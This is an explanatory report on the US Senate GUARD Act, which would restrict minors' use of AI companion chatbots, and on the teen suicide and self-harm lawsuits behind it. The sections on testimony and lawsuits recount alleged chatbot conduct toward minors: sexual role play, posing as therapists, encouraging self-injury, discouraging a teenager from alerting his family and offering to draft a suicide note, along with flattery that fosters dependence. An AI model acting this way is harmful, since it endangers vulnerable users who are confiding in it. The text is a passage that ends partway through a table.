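# The GUARD Act: the US Senate bill on AI chatbots and minors that the Judiciary Committee approved 22-0

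## The committee vote of April 30, 2026 and the bill it approved

The GUARD Act (S. 3062) is a US Senate bill that would bar people under 18 from using AI companions, meaning chatbots that play the part of a friend, a partner or a fictional character. GUARD stands for Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the bill on October 28, 2025, with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, as chief cosponsor. On April 30, 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee replaced the bill's entire text with a narrower version and voted 22-0 to send it to the full Senate.

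All twelve Republicans and all ten Democrats on the committee voted yes. Thom Tillis, Eric Schmitt, Chris Coons, Mazie Hirono, Alex Padilla and Peter Welch did so by proxy, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Results of Executive Business Meeting* (2026). A proxy is an instruction that an absent senator leaves for a particular vote. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Rules of Procedure* allow proxies, but the committee can send a bill onward only if a majority of its members are present and a majority of those present support it. Sixteen senators were present and all voted yes, so the bill would have been approved without the proxies. Tillis, Schmitt, Coons and Padilla had voted in person on nominations at the same meeting, so their use of proxies is poor evidence that they were indifferent to the bill.

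The GUARD Act vote was the only unanimous one of the eight roll calls the committee held that day. The committee also approved three judicial nominees 12-10 on party lines and a carjacking bill 18-4.

Before the roll call on the GUARD Act, the committee adopted Hawley's substitute, an amendment that replaced all of the bill's text after the opening formula. The committee adopted it by unanimous consent, which means that nobody objected and no separate vote was needed.

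### Chatbots, companions and the bill's four parts

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT, for example, composes a reply when someone asks about an essay, a recipe or a rash. The bill covers chatbots like this, whose answers the maker has not fully written in advance. It excludes tools that can handle only a narrow purpose, which would plausibly include a train company's assistant that can only answer questions about timetables.

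Companion chatbots use the same technology for a different purpose. On Character.AI, users talk with invented characters that keep a name and a personality and can carry on something like a friendship or a romance. The two kinds overlap, since people can also confide in ChatGPT, and much of the argument over the bill is about how to distinguish them.

The committee adopted the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), which has four main provisions. It bars companies from letting minors use AI companions. It requires companies to verify that each holder of a companion account is an adult, using a method more reliable than a typed birth date. It requires every AI chatbot offered to the public, companion or not, to disclose that it is a machine and that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. It also creates federal crimes, punishable by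 fines, for making a chatbot publicly available while knowing or recklessly ignoring that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or induces them to suicide, self-injury or violence. These provisions would take effect 180 days after the bill became law.

### From committee to law

A committee vote comes fairly early in a bill's life. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the usual order. A senator introduces a bill, and the Senate refers it to the committee responsible for the subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can handle, so the chair has the main say over which ones they consider. The committee may hold a hearing, where witnesses speak, and then a markup, where members amend the bill and vote on it. If a majority agrees, the committee reports the bill, which means it returns the bill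 to the Senate with a recommendation. The bill then goes on a calendar of measures eligible for debate.

The Judiciary Committee's panel on crime and counterterrorism heard from parents at a hearing in September 2025, the month before Hawley introduced the GUARD Act. Chuck Grassley of Iowa, the committee's chair, reported the bill on May 11, 2026, and it became No. 406 on the Senate calendar, where it remains. The legislative tracker Bill Sponsor lists it as reported "without written report." This makes the bill slightly harder to interpret, because a committee would normally use a written report to explain its definitions.

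The remaining steps are harder, and many bills sit on the calendar until the two-year Congress ends. The majority leader can ask for unanimous consent to consider a bill, but a single senator can block this by objecting. The leader can instead move to consider the bill, and opponents can prolong debate until three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60 senators, votes to end it. The House must then pass the same text. The president then has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto the bill, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

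The April 30 vote settled which text the committee recommends and made the bill eligible for debate. It put no duty on any company and did not commit any senator, including the 22 who voted, to supporting the bill on the floor. The wording can still change because senators can offer more amendments there. As of June 29, the bill was still awaiting a Senate vote, according to ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), a critique from a technology-policy think tank.

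### Two texts under one name

Two versions of the GUARD Act are in circulation. The official print, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), contains both, with the old one struck through and the new one after it in italics. The introduced text is the version that Hawley filed on October 28, 2025. The reported text is the substitute that the committee adopted on April 30 and the Senate printed on May 11. The reported text is now before the Senate, so "the bill" means that version unless otherwise specified. The short title ends in "2025" in the introduced text and "2026" in the reported one. The substitute narrowed the bill's duties, mainly by limiting the age checks to AI companions, and raised the maximum fines from $100,000 to $250,000.

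Several news reports of the vote described the bill as introduced rather than the amended version the committee approved. The first version of Roll Call's *Ban on kids’ companion chatbots advanced by Senate committee* gave a penalty of $100,000 and said chatbots would have to remind users every 30 minutes that they are not human. Neither detail was in the approved text. The committee adopted the amendment during the markup and released it afterwards, as Roll Call explained when it updated the story. The update still included an outdated sentence saying that chatbot providers in general would have to verify ages.

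Other outlets made similar mistakes. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors* also put the fine at $100,000. A day after the vote, eWeek's *Senate Panel Votes 22-0 to Restrict AI Chatbots for Children* (2026) listed designing and developing a harmful companion among the offenses, although the reported text punishes only making a chatbot publicly available. Medill News Service, Northwestern University's journalism wire, wrote the following week that all chatbots would have to check ages and that the vote took place on April 29.

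Criticism of the bill also has to be checked against the version it addressed. NetChoice, a technology trade group, called the bill an "overinclusive, blunt mechanism" before the markup. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warned on April 27 that companies would "block minors entirely" rather than parse fine distinctions. Both were responding to the public text that the committee was about to replace. Some of their objections still apply to the reported text, but others largely do not.

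### What senators said at the markup

Hawley told the committee that the bill was "very modest" and that its sponsors "could've gone a lot broader," Duball reported in *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate* for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Hawley also stressed that the bill does not ban chatbots altogether and that companies could still offer children age-appropriate ones for learning and leisure.

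He also argued that the richest companies in history "are able to get by without a modicum of accountability," a line that The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, quoted in its statement on the vote. Parents who blame chatbots for their children's deaths or self-injury were in the room, and more than 400 parents had written to the committee beforehand.

Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican and one of the lead sponsors, argued that companies able to build machines that solve some of the hardest problems can also build safeguards against steering children toward suicide. Her remarks are quoted in her office's *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Priorities Advanced out of Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Her argument is a fair reply to a company that has not tried, but it is weaker against one that has tried and still sees its safeguards fail now and then, because a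 model's general ability does not guarantee reliable behavior in every conversation. John Cornyn of Texas also supported the bill, describing it in his office's *Cornyn Backs AI Guardrails to Prevent Child Abuse* (2026) as building on the work of states like his own.

Padilla, a California Democrat, voted yes but had "questions and concerns" about privacy and data security in the age checks. He said senators could still "fine tune" that part of the bill. These concerns apply to adults at least as much as to children, because a company cannot identify the minors using its AI companions without checking every user. Adults would have to hand over identity documents or bank-linked information to keep using them.

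Three other Democrats, Amy Klobuchar, Cory Booker and Sheldon Whitehouse, used the debate to call for the repeal of Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online services from liability for what other people post on them. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* explains that a court may not treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, though the service can still be held liable for content it developed itself. If a user defames a neighbor on a social network, the neighbor can generally sue the user but not the network. Whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's output is unsettled, as the Congressional Research Service has noted, since no outside user wrote it.

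The three senators argued that if Congress is going to protect children from chatbots, it should also protect them on other online platforms, where Section 230 stands in the way of lawsuits. The GUARD Act does not amend Section 230, but the senators were not dissenting from its sponsors. In December, Senator Durbin's office (2025) had announced a bill to end Section 230, and all ten sponsors it named sit on the Judiciary Committee, including Hawley, Blumenthal and Grassley.

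Blumenthal ended his remarks by warning, "This bill is not across the finish line," according to the transcript in his office's *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*. He predicted that companies would send "armies of lawyers and lobbyists" to work on his colleagues in private, whatever they said in public, and that senators would hear a great deal about the First Amendment and free enterprise. Koch (2026), in *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, reported that Hawley told Fox News the vote had already overcome a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry." These are the sponsors' descriptions of their opponents, and Blumenthal's presents constitutional objections as a lobbying tactic before anyone has answered them. Other members also acknowledged an uphill battle to final passage, Whitford (2026) reported the same day in *US Senate AI bill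 would bar kids, teens from companion chatbot use*.

### How much agreement 22-0 represents

Two senators who voted for the GUARD Act, Ted Cruz (R-Texas) and Adam Schiff (D-California), had introduced a competing bill, the CHATBOT Act, earlier that week with two colleagues from outside the committee. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz, Curtis, Schiff Introduce New Bill Giving Parents Control* describes "family accounts" that would let parents supervise their children's use of chatbots. The GUARD Act would instead bar minors from AI companions regardless of their parents' wishes. The Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, later approved the CHATBOT Act, also unanimously, according to its announcement.

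Medill reported that Cruz asked for revisions immediately after voting for the GUARD Act. He cited the Alpha School in Texas, which he said had produced "extraordinary results" by using AI with children. Medill described this as an objection to a total ban on chatbots for children, but neither text contains such a ban. His concern applies only if a tutoring program could count as an AI companion, which depends on the bill's definition.

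A senator who votes to report a bill is saying that the Senate should take it up, and may still dislike some of its clauses. A no vote was also unattractive because committees rarely mark up a bill they do not expect to pass, and members would have cast it in front of bereaved parents. Still, no member of either party was prepared to go on record against the bill, and Hawley's substitute is the only amendment in the committee's results, so members with reservations were willing to leave them for later.

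Sponsorship is a better gauge of commitment, because a senator has to volunteer for it. Nine of the 22 senators who voted for the bill had sponsored it, including Coons, who joined on the day of the vote. The printed bill lists 20 sponsors, thirteen Democrats and seven Republicans. Adding the eleven sponsors from outside the committee to the 22 who voted yes gives 33 senators who have backed the bill, 27 short of the 60 it would need to overcome a filibuster. Most of the others have not had to take a position yet, so actual support may be much higher. The bill would also have to pass the House, where, as Duball pointed out, two earlier children's online safety bills stalled after the Senate had approved them.

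## The deaths, parents' testimony and lawsuits behind the bill

On September 16, 2025, three parents told a Senate subcommittee that chatbots had pushed their sons toward suicide or self-harm. Hawley chaired the hearing and introduced the GUARD Act six weeks later. Two of the boys, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, had died, and the third was living in a treatment center. All three families had sued the companies involved. The parents of 13-year-old Juliana Peralta had also sued, and her case became public on the day of the hearing.

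Three of the four children used Character.AI. Adam Raine used ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, so his case is the hardest to fit into a bill about companion chatbots. No court has decided whether a chatbot caused any of the three deaths.

### What the subcommittee heard

The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), lists five witnesses. Megan Garcia, a lawyer from Orlando, is Sewell's mother, and Matthew Raine, of Orange County, California, is Adam's father. A mother from East Texas testified as Jane Doe. The two experts were Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, and Mitch Prinstein, chief of psychology at the American Psychological Association.

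Hawley said he had invited Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and representatives of other companies, but none came. The witnesses spoke under oath, but nobody in the room disputed or tested their accounts. NPR's *Their teenage sons died by suicide* reports that OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's maker all said, when asked for comment, that they were redesigning their chatbots to make them safer.

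Torney's group had tested chatbots using accounts that looked like those of teenagers. He reported in his written testimony, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), that Meta AI, the assistant built into Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook, responded appropriately in only about one in five conversations that clearly referred to suicide or self-harm. The Washington Post reviewed the tests and corroborated many of the results. Torney also suggested that long conversations go wrong because a model can consider only a limited amount of text when it replies, so a growing conversation can crowd out its safety instructions.

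Tests like these show that a product can fail, but they are weak evidence of how often it fails in ordinary use, because testers look for failures. Meta had already made a similar objection. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee quoted an unnamed Meta spokesman who had dismissed earlier reports of sexual conversations with minors as "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical." The objection is fair about frequency, but it doesn't address what happened to Jane Doe's son, who was an ordinary user of another company's product.

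Torney told the senators that three in four teenagers had used AI companions and that only 37 percent of parents knew their children were using AI, and Katie Britt repeated the two figures together. According to the footnotes in his written testimony, the first figure comes from a 2025 survey about companions and the second from a 2024 study of generative AI in general. Together they do not show how many parents are unaware that their child has an AI companion. Torney also used a broad definition of a companion, which included ChatGPT whenever someone uses it for emotional support.

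Prinstein explained that teenagers might be especially susceptible because puberty makes the brain highly sensitive to social feedback years before self-control matures. This makes a chatbot that nearly always agrees unusually attractive. He argued that time spent with such a chatbot also replaces practice at handling disagreements with real people. Psychologists have studied adolescent friendships for decades and have linked their quality to health much later in life, but they know far less about chatbots. In a footnote to his written testimony, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), Prinstein disclosed that several of the papers he cited were preprints or preliminary data. He told Britt that the field needed "desperately more research" on long-term effects. His argument is a reasonable basis for caution, but it cannot establish what happened to any particular child.

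Britt asked each witness to name one change they wanted. Torney asked for "robust age assurance and no AI companions for minors." Garcia wanted age verification that would keep everyone under 18 off chatbots. Prinstein wanted frequent reminders that a chatbot is not human and a rule against chatbots calling themselves therapists. The GUARD Act contains some form of each proposal.

The senators running the hearing had emphasized lawsuits more. Hawley said letting victims sue was "the reform we ought to start with," and Dick Durbin of Illinois described a bill that would create a federal right to do so. Raine called parental controls the bare minimum. His answer does not fit an age limit very well, because he also said he would not want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old the way ChatGPT had talked to his son.

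Two days later, Hawley demanded internal documents about chatbot policies from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). Garcia and the Raines were among four parents who wrote to the leaders of the Judiciary and Commerce committees before the April 2026 markup and planned to attend it, Axios reported in *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026).

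### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell was 14 when he died in February 2024. According to his mother's complaint, he had used Character.AI for about ten months. Garcia testified that its characters had engaged him in sexual role play and presented themselves as romantic partners, and that some had posed as licensed psychotherapists. She said that when he confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him it was a machine or that he should talk to a person.

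On his last night, Sewell asked the character what would happen if he came home to it right away. It replied, "Please do, my sweet king." The reply does not mention death and may only have been continuing a love story. Garcia's case was largely about the app's design, which let that story continue with a 14-year-old who had already disclosed suicidal thoughts.

Garcia sued in federal court in Florida in October 2024. The defendants were Character Technologies, which makes the app; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google, which had rehired both men. She brought claims for wrongful death, negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices. Her lawyers have described the case as the country's first wrongful-death suit against an AI company.

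The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing partly that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept that argument at that stage and let most of the claims proceed. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group whose lawyers represented Garcia, stressed that the claims against Google and the founders had also survived. Conway had concluded that Garcia "sufficiently alleged" that Google assisted Character.AI and knew of the dangers. At this point in a case, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether they would justify a remedy, so Conway did not rule on whether Google actually knew of the dangers.

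On January 7, 2026, before the case reached a jury, the parties told the court that they had reached a "mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims," according to the filing quoted in AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). That period ended in April, and there is no public sign that either side reopened the case. The settlement terms are undisclosed.

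The defendants also settled four other cases, as Clare Duffy of CNN reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Companies settle for many reasons, including cost and publicity, so the settlements are weak evidence about what the chatbots did.

### Juliana Peralta and the boy from Texas

Amy Klobuchar told the subcommittee that Juliana died in 2023 and that her parents did not learn about her conversations with Character.AI until 2025. IAPP's *Age content restrictions could be coming next for AI chatbots* reported that her parents sued on the day of the hearing. Their complaint described about three months of use, much of it with a character called Hero. The family alleged that Juliana told the chatbot she was suicidal and that the app did not alert anyone or end the conversation.

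Her family lived in Colorado, one of the four states AFP listed in the January settlements. *Google, Character.AI To Settle Suicide, Violent Content Suits* (Kang, 2026) reported that the settled cases involved the suicides of two teenagers, presumably Sewell and Juliana.

Jane Doe's son, who survived, downloaded Character.AI in 2023, when Apple's app store rated it suitable for ages 12 and up. Doe said he changed within months from a sociable teenager into one who had daily panic attacks, hid in his room, lost 20 pounds and injured himself. The family had set screen-time limits and parental controls, and he had no social media accounts.

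Hawley displayed parts of the boy's conversations on posters. In one, a character described hurting itself and said it was telling him "because I love you a lot." In another, the chatbot blamed his parents for his injuries. When he wrote that he would show them his scars, the chatbot replied, "Bro, that ain't the move." Doe testified that the chatbot had also sent him sexual material and had described killing his parents as an understandable response to their limits on his screen time.

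Doe sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in the fall of 2024. She said the company forced the dispute into arbitration, a private process without a jury, by relying on terms her son had supposedly accepted at 15. The terms capped the company's liability at $100. Hawley described this as an offer of $100, and Doe agreed, but it was a cap in a standard contract, not a settlement offer. The same confusion appears in the full headline of Belanger's *After child's trauma, chatbot maker allegedly forced mom to arbitration* (2025), which refers to a "$100 payout."

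Even without the exaggeration, the cap is objectionable because suing over almost any injury to a child would cost more than the family could recover. Doe also complained that arbitration kept the case out of public view. Raine shared that concern, and in answering senators' written questions in *Questions for the Record* (2025), he objected to companies using contract terms to conceal evidence that a product had hurt children. The January settlements covered Texas cases, so they probably included Doe's suit.

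### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam, who was 16, died in April 2025 after about six months of increasingly personal conversations with ChatGPT, which his parents thought of as a study tool. Torney said Adam began with questions about college majors and careers and gradually moved to emotional support and the meaning of life. About a week after his death, his family got into his phone, expecting to find evidence of bullying or an online dare, and found the conversations.

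Matthew Raine's written testimony, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), quotes ChatGPT messages that are more direct than anything in Sewell's last exchange. When Adam wrote that he felt close only to his brother and ChatGPT, it replied that his brother had seen only part of him, while it had seen everything and was "Still listening. Still your friend." When Adam wanted to leave a sign of his intentions so that his family would find it and stop him, ChatGPT told him not to. According to his father, it also offered to write a suicide note and gave him practical advice on his last night.

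ChatGPT did show Adam hotline information, which his father called "cursory" because the conversation always continued afterward. Raine also testified that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. That number is less informative than the quotations because a message urging someone to call a suicide hotline also mentions suicide.

Adam's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on August 26, 2025. They brought claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that OpenAI could have made ChatGPT end conversations about self-harm, as it already did with requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to. They also allege that OpenAI cut safety testing for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, from months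 to a week to beat a competitor.

On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI published a post acknowledging that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which is close to Torney's explanation. In its answer to the court that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It argued that Adam had serious risk factors before he used ChatGPT and had broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The two sides may both be right about the number of referrals, but they disagree about whether a referral is an adequate safeguard when the user ignores it and the chatbot continues the conversation.

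The case is still pending. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate it with eleven other suits against OpenAI, under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Coordination puts separate lawsuits before one judge, who can manage their evidence and legal questions together. OpenAI supported the petition and Raine opposed it. Murphy also paused the cases until a coordinating judge took over.

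Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen suits by July, and that plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court the number could reach 50 or more. Swift expected the litigation to last for years. In October, lawyers filed four more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) wrote in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that these were likely to join the same proceeding. Some plaintiffs in the coordinated cases are adults, whom a ban on companions for minors would not protect.

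### Why causation in a suicide is hard to prove

The chat logs are the best evidence in these cases. If they are authentic, they record what the chatbot wrote, when it wrote it and what the child had already disclosed. Only parts of them are public. Families and their lawyers selected most of the published excerpts, and Garcia testified that she had not been allowed to see her son's final messages because Character Technologies called them trade secrets. Claims about why a company designed its product in a particular way need other evidence, such as internal documents and testimony. No court has yet made findings about the logs or the design claims.

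Even with a complete log, no one could tell what a child would have done without the chatbot. Depressed teenagers may seek out a chatbot because they are in distress, so heavy use can be a symptom, a cause or both. When Durbin asked the parents what early signs they had noticed, Garcia said her son had isolated himself and lost interest in hiking and fishing, and Raine said Adam had avoided him for the last month or so. Prinstein said some of these were signs of depression. One would expect such signs whether the chatbot had made a healthy child ill or the child had become ill for another reason and then turned to the chatbot.

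Timing can help separate the possibilities. Doe said her son had never injured himself before and that his first injuries coincided with the message in which the character introduced the idea. This is better evidence than a general decline over several months would be, although she was reconstructing the sequence half a year later. Raine's strongest point was about a single reply from ChatGPT. He believes Adam would be alive if it had encouraged him to let his family find out. Many people would find that plausible, but it cannot be tested.

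Raine cited Altman's estimate that 1,500 people a week might talk to ChatGPT about suicide and then kill themselves. Altman assumed that a tenth of the people who die by suicide worldwide, about 15,000 a week, used ChatGPT, because a tenth of the world did. The calculation would give the same result if ChatGPT had no effect on suicide or prevented some, so it is not evidence that ChatGPT causes suicides. It does show that OpenAI has many chances to intervene, which is a reason to expect good safeguards.

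The families also need a court to treat a suicide as a foreseeable result of how a chatbot works. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own independent act, which breaks the legal link between someone else's carelessness and the death. They have made exceptions, for example where a hospital had a duty to protect a suicidal patient. The families' position is stronger where the child had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts, because the danger was then visible in the conversation.

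### What product liability asks

In a product liability case, much of the argument is about the product's design rather than the child's state of mind. A plaintiff can claim that the design was unreasonably dangerous or that the company failed to warn about a known risk. Under strict liability, the plaintiff does not have to prove the company was careless.

In the memorandum that accompanied their petition, the plaintiffs' lawyers in the coordinated cases listed as defects ChatGPT's memory for intimate details, its humanlike expressions of empathy, and its tendency to affirm whatever the user feels and to prolong conversations. Many customers like these features. California courts can weigh a design's risks against its benefits, and once a plaintiff has shown that the design caused an injury, the company has to prove that the benefits are greater. The availability of a safer alternative matters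 a great deal in that comparison. Raine told the senators that ChatGPT already shuts down some political conversations and could do the same for conversations about suicide. That suggests the change is feasible, though a chatbot that ends every such conversation might also cut off someone who had nobody else to talk to.

Families still have to prove causation, but not that the chatbot was the only cause. In California, they generally need to show that the defect was a substantial factor in the harm. Adam's earlier risk factors would therefore help OpenAI but not necessarily defeat his parents' claim.

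The companies can also argue that product law does not apply because a chatbot is a service or a form of speech. Richard Blumenthal rejected this at the hearing, comparing AI to a toaster or a car and saying that a driver is not to blame for a crash when the brakes were defective. The comparison helps explain why good parenting is no defense to a bad design, but it makes causation look too easy to prove. Failed brakes keep a car from slowing down whatever the driver wants, while a chatbot can cause this kind of harm only by influencing what a person decides. Conway allowed Garcia to treat Character.AI as a product where her claims concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Because Garcia settled, no appeals court will review that distinction in her case.

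Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, following Florida in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main charge is that the company made unfounded safety claims about harmful products. This charge mostly avoids the question of whether a chatbot caused a particular teenager's death, which is harder to decide than whether a company misled the public.

### How the bill would have applied

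The GUARD Act would not apply to past conduct, but the four cases are a good test of its scope. The table applies the bill's text, as reported by the committee, to the facts as the families describe them.

| Child | Product | Ban on companions for minors | Other relevant provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer, 14 | Character.AI | Would apply | Sexual-content and suicide offenses; disclosure that the chatbot provides no psychological services |
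| Juliana Peralta, 13 | Character.AI | Would apply | Suicide offense |
| Jane Doe's son, 15 when he supposedly accepted the terms | Character.AI | Would apply | Sexual-content offense; self-injury and violence offense |
| Adam Raine, 16 | ChatGPT | Depends on whether ChatGPT counts as a companion | Suicide offense; disclosure that the chatbot is a machine |

The ban would have covered the three children on Character.AI without proof that a chatbot caused them harm, because it would make it illegal for a company to let any minor use a companion. The age check would also have mattered, because an app store had presented the product to parents as suitable for ages 12 and up. Character.AI has since barred minors from open-ended conversations with its characters.

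The criminal offenses cover every chatbot, including ChatGPT, but they would be harder to apply because the government would have to prove that the company knew of the danger to minors or recklessly ignored it. A tragic conversation alone would not prove that. Raine testified that OpenAI's systems had flagged messages like Adam's internally and that the company contacted neither parents nor authorities. If the evidence confirms this, it would help prosecutors show that the company knew of a danger, but they would also have to connect that knowledge to minors. Any fine would go to the government, so the families would still have to seek compensation through their lawsuits.

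The disclosures would probably have helped Adam the least. His father did not suggest that Adam had mistaken ChatGPT for a person, and Adam had already ignored repeated referrals to a hotline. Keeping him off ChatGPT, or at least off the version that called itself his friend, would have required the ban. ChatGPT became a companion, by Torney's definition, when Adam began to rely on it for emotional support. But the bill's definition depends on what the software does, and a company could argue that it doesn't cover a product sold for homework and office work.

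## What counts as an AI companion under the bill

The reported text defines an AI companion by how a chatbot behaves with users, regardless of what its maker built or sold it for. A company therefore can't escape the definition by relabeling its product, but it may also struggle to tell in advance whether a general assistant such as ChatGPT counts as one. The bill's age checks and ban on minors apply only to companions.

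McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported for NPR that technology companies were trying to write state safety rules in ways that exempt some of their key products.

### The three requirements

The U.S. Senate's printed text sets three requirements, and a product must meet all of them to be an AI companion:

1. It is an AI chatbot, a term with its own definition.
2. It does at least one of the following:
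   - gives "persistent responses suggesting affection or attachment" toward the user;
   - engages in "interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user";
   - presents a persistent identity, persona or character, and also "holds itself out as a sentient being, fictional character, or social entity."
3. It does so in a way that simulates "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction" with the user.

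Clause (A) of the bill covers affection and emotional disclosures, and clause (B) covers the persona. To hold itself out as something, a chatbot has to present itself that way to its users. A travel assistant named Max has a persistent identity, but the name alone doesn't make it a companion. Max would also have to present itself as some kind of being or character, in a way that resembles a relationship.

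It is unclear whether "sustained" describes only the relationship or also the emotional interaction. A single emotional exchange might be enough to meet the definition under the first reading, but one sympathetic reply never would be under the second. The second, narrower reading seems better because courts often apply an adjective at the head of a short list to everything in the list, and the bill uses a single "a" for the whole phrase. It isn't certain, though, and the committee left no written report that might settle the question.

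Emotional disclosures raise a different problem because they come from the user, and the company controls only how its chatbot replies. A teenager who tells a chatbot about a breakup has made an emotional disclosure, whatever the product is for, and the bill requires only affection to be persistent. In these cases, whether the chatbot counts as an AI companion depends almost entirely on whether its replies simulate a relationship or emotional interaction.

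### What the committee changed

In the U.S. Senate's print of the introduced bill, an AI companion was a chatbot that gave "adaptive, human-like responses" and that its maker had designed to "encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, companionship, therapeutic communication, or interpersonal or emotional interaction. Almost every modern chatbot gives humanlike responses, so whether one counted as a companion depended mostly on the design requirement, and the word "facilitate" does little to narrow that requirement.

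The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argued in April that the old definition could cover a homework helper that says "good question," a customer-service bot that apologizes, or a general assistant that asks follow-up questions. In an earlier critique, EFF had said the definition would easily cover ChatGPT. These readings stretched the definition, but they were not absurd, since a friendly tone does make a conversation feel more interpersonal.

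The substitute removed most of the basis for objections that the definition was too broad. A chatbot no longer counts as an AI companion just because it is friendly, so an ordinary search engine or algebra helper should fall outside the definition. EFF acknowledged in *Congress Narrowed The GUARD Act, But Serious Problems Remain* (2026) that Congress had improved the bill.

Dropping the word "designed" works in the other direction. Under the introduced text, a company could have defended itself by showing that it built an office assistant and that friendship was an unplanned use. The reported text removes that defense, so if an assistant keeps telling users that it cares about them, the company's intent doesn't matter. The government would rely less on design documents and more on conversation logs. It is hard to say whether this makes the definition broader for general assistants, because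 "facilitate" might have covered them anyway.

The phrase "therapeutic communication" also disappeared, but most therapy chatbots would probably still count as AI companions. People use them to disclose emotions, and the software usually responds like a sympathetic listener. A program that only walked users through a fixed set of breathing exercises would be more likely to fall outside the definition.

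The old definition is still in circulation. Representatives Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced a House companion bill on the day of the committee vote. That bill, the *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), repeats the October 2025 definition word for word, so the two chambers would have to choose between the old and new definitions. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which supports the bill, also mistakenly quoted the old definition in *Victory! The GUARD Act Advances Out of Committee*, which celebrated the vote.

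In its June critique, ITIF described companions as chatbots "designed to show empathy, ask personal questions, and provide emotional support," and included personalized tutors and coaches. That description is closer to the bill as introduced than to the version the committee reported. Under the reported version, a tutor does not become a companion by encouraging a student or even asking a personal question.

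### The wider term "AI chatbot"

The bill defines an AI chatbot as an online service or application that takes open-ended input and produces responses that depend on the context and are not fully determined in advance. The input can be ordinary language or a mix of forms, such as speech and images. ChatGPT qualifies, as do most voice assistants and probably the AI summaries on search pages. Telephone menus and video game characters with fully scripted lines do not qualify.

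The bill excludes a narrow tool only if it meets two conditions. The tool must give only "contextualized replies," and it must be "unable to respond on a range of topics" outside a narrow, specified purpose. The bill does not explain what a contextualized reply is. Nearly every chatbot replies in context, so this condition, read literally, would disqualify very few products from the exclusion.

The other condition is stricter because of the word "unable." A shop might build its customer-service bot on a general-purpose model and instruct it to discuss only orders and returns. A persistent customer might still persuade the bot to write a poem. The shop would argue that a bot that normally refuses is unable in practice, and the government could respond that instructing a bot to refuse doesn't make it unable. A court would have to decide. To avoid the argument, the shop could add a separate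 filter that blocks everything off topic.

A tool that meets both conditions is not an AI chatbot, so it cannot be an AI companion either. A talking toy that could only tell bedtime stories might therefore escape the bill entirely, even if it told the child every night how much it had missed them. The exemption would be hard to keep, because children talk to toys about everything and the maker would have to ensure that the toy could not respond on other topics.

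### Seven products

The table applies the reported text to seven products. "Probably" marks results that a court could reasonably reject.

| Product | AI chatbot? | Affection, disclosures or persona? | Simulated relationship or emotional interaction? | AI companion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play character app | Yes | Persona, often affection | Yes | Clearly yes |
| General assistant used for homework | Yes | None, or only a name | No | Clearly no, on this use alone |
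| The same assistant after a teenager confides in it for weeks | Yes | Disclosures, sometimes affection | Probably | A court would have to decide |
| Tutor that plays a historical figure | Usually | Persona, probably | Not in an ordinary lesson | Probably no |
| Game character with generated dialogue | Depends on its range of topics | Persona | Depends on the character's role | No for a shopkeeper; a court might have to decide for a friend or lover |
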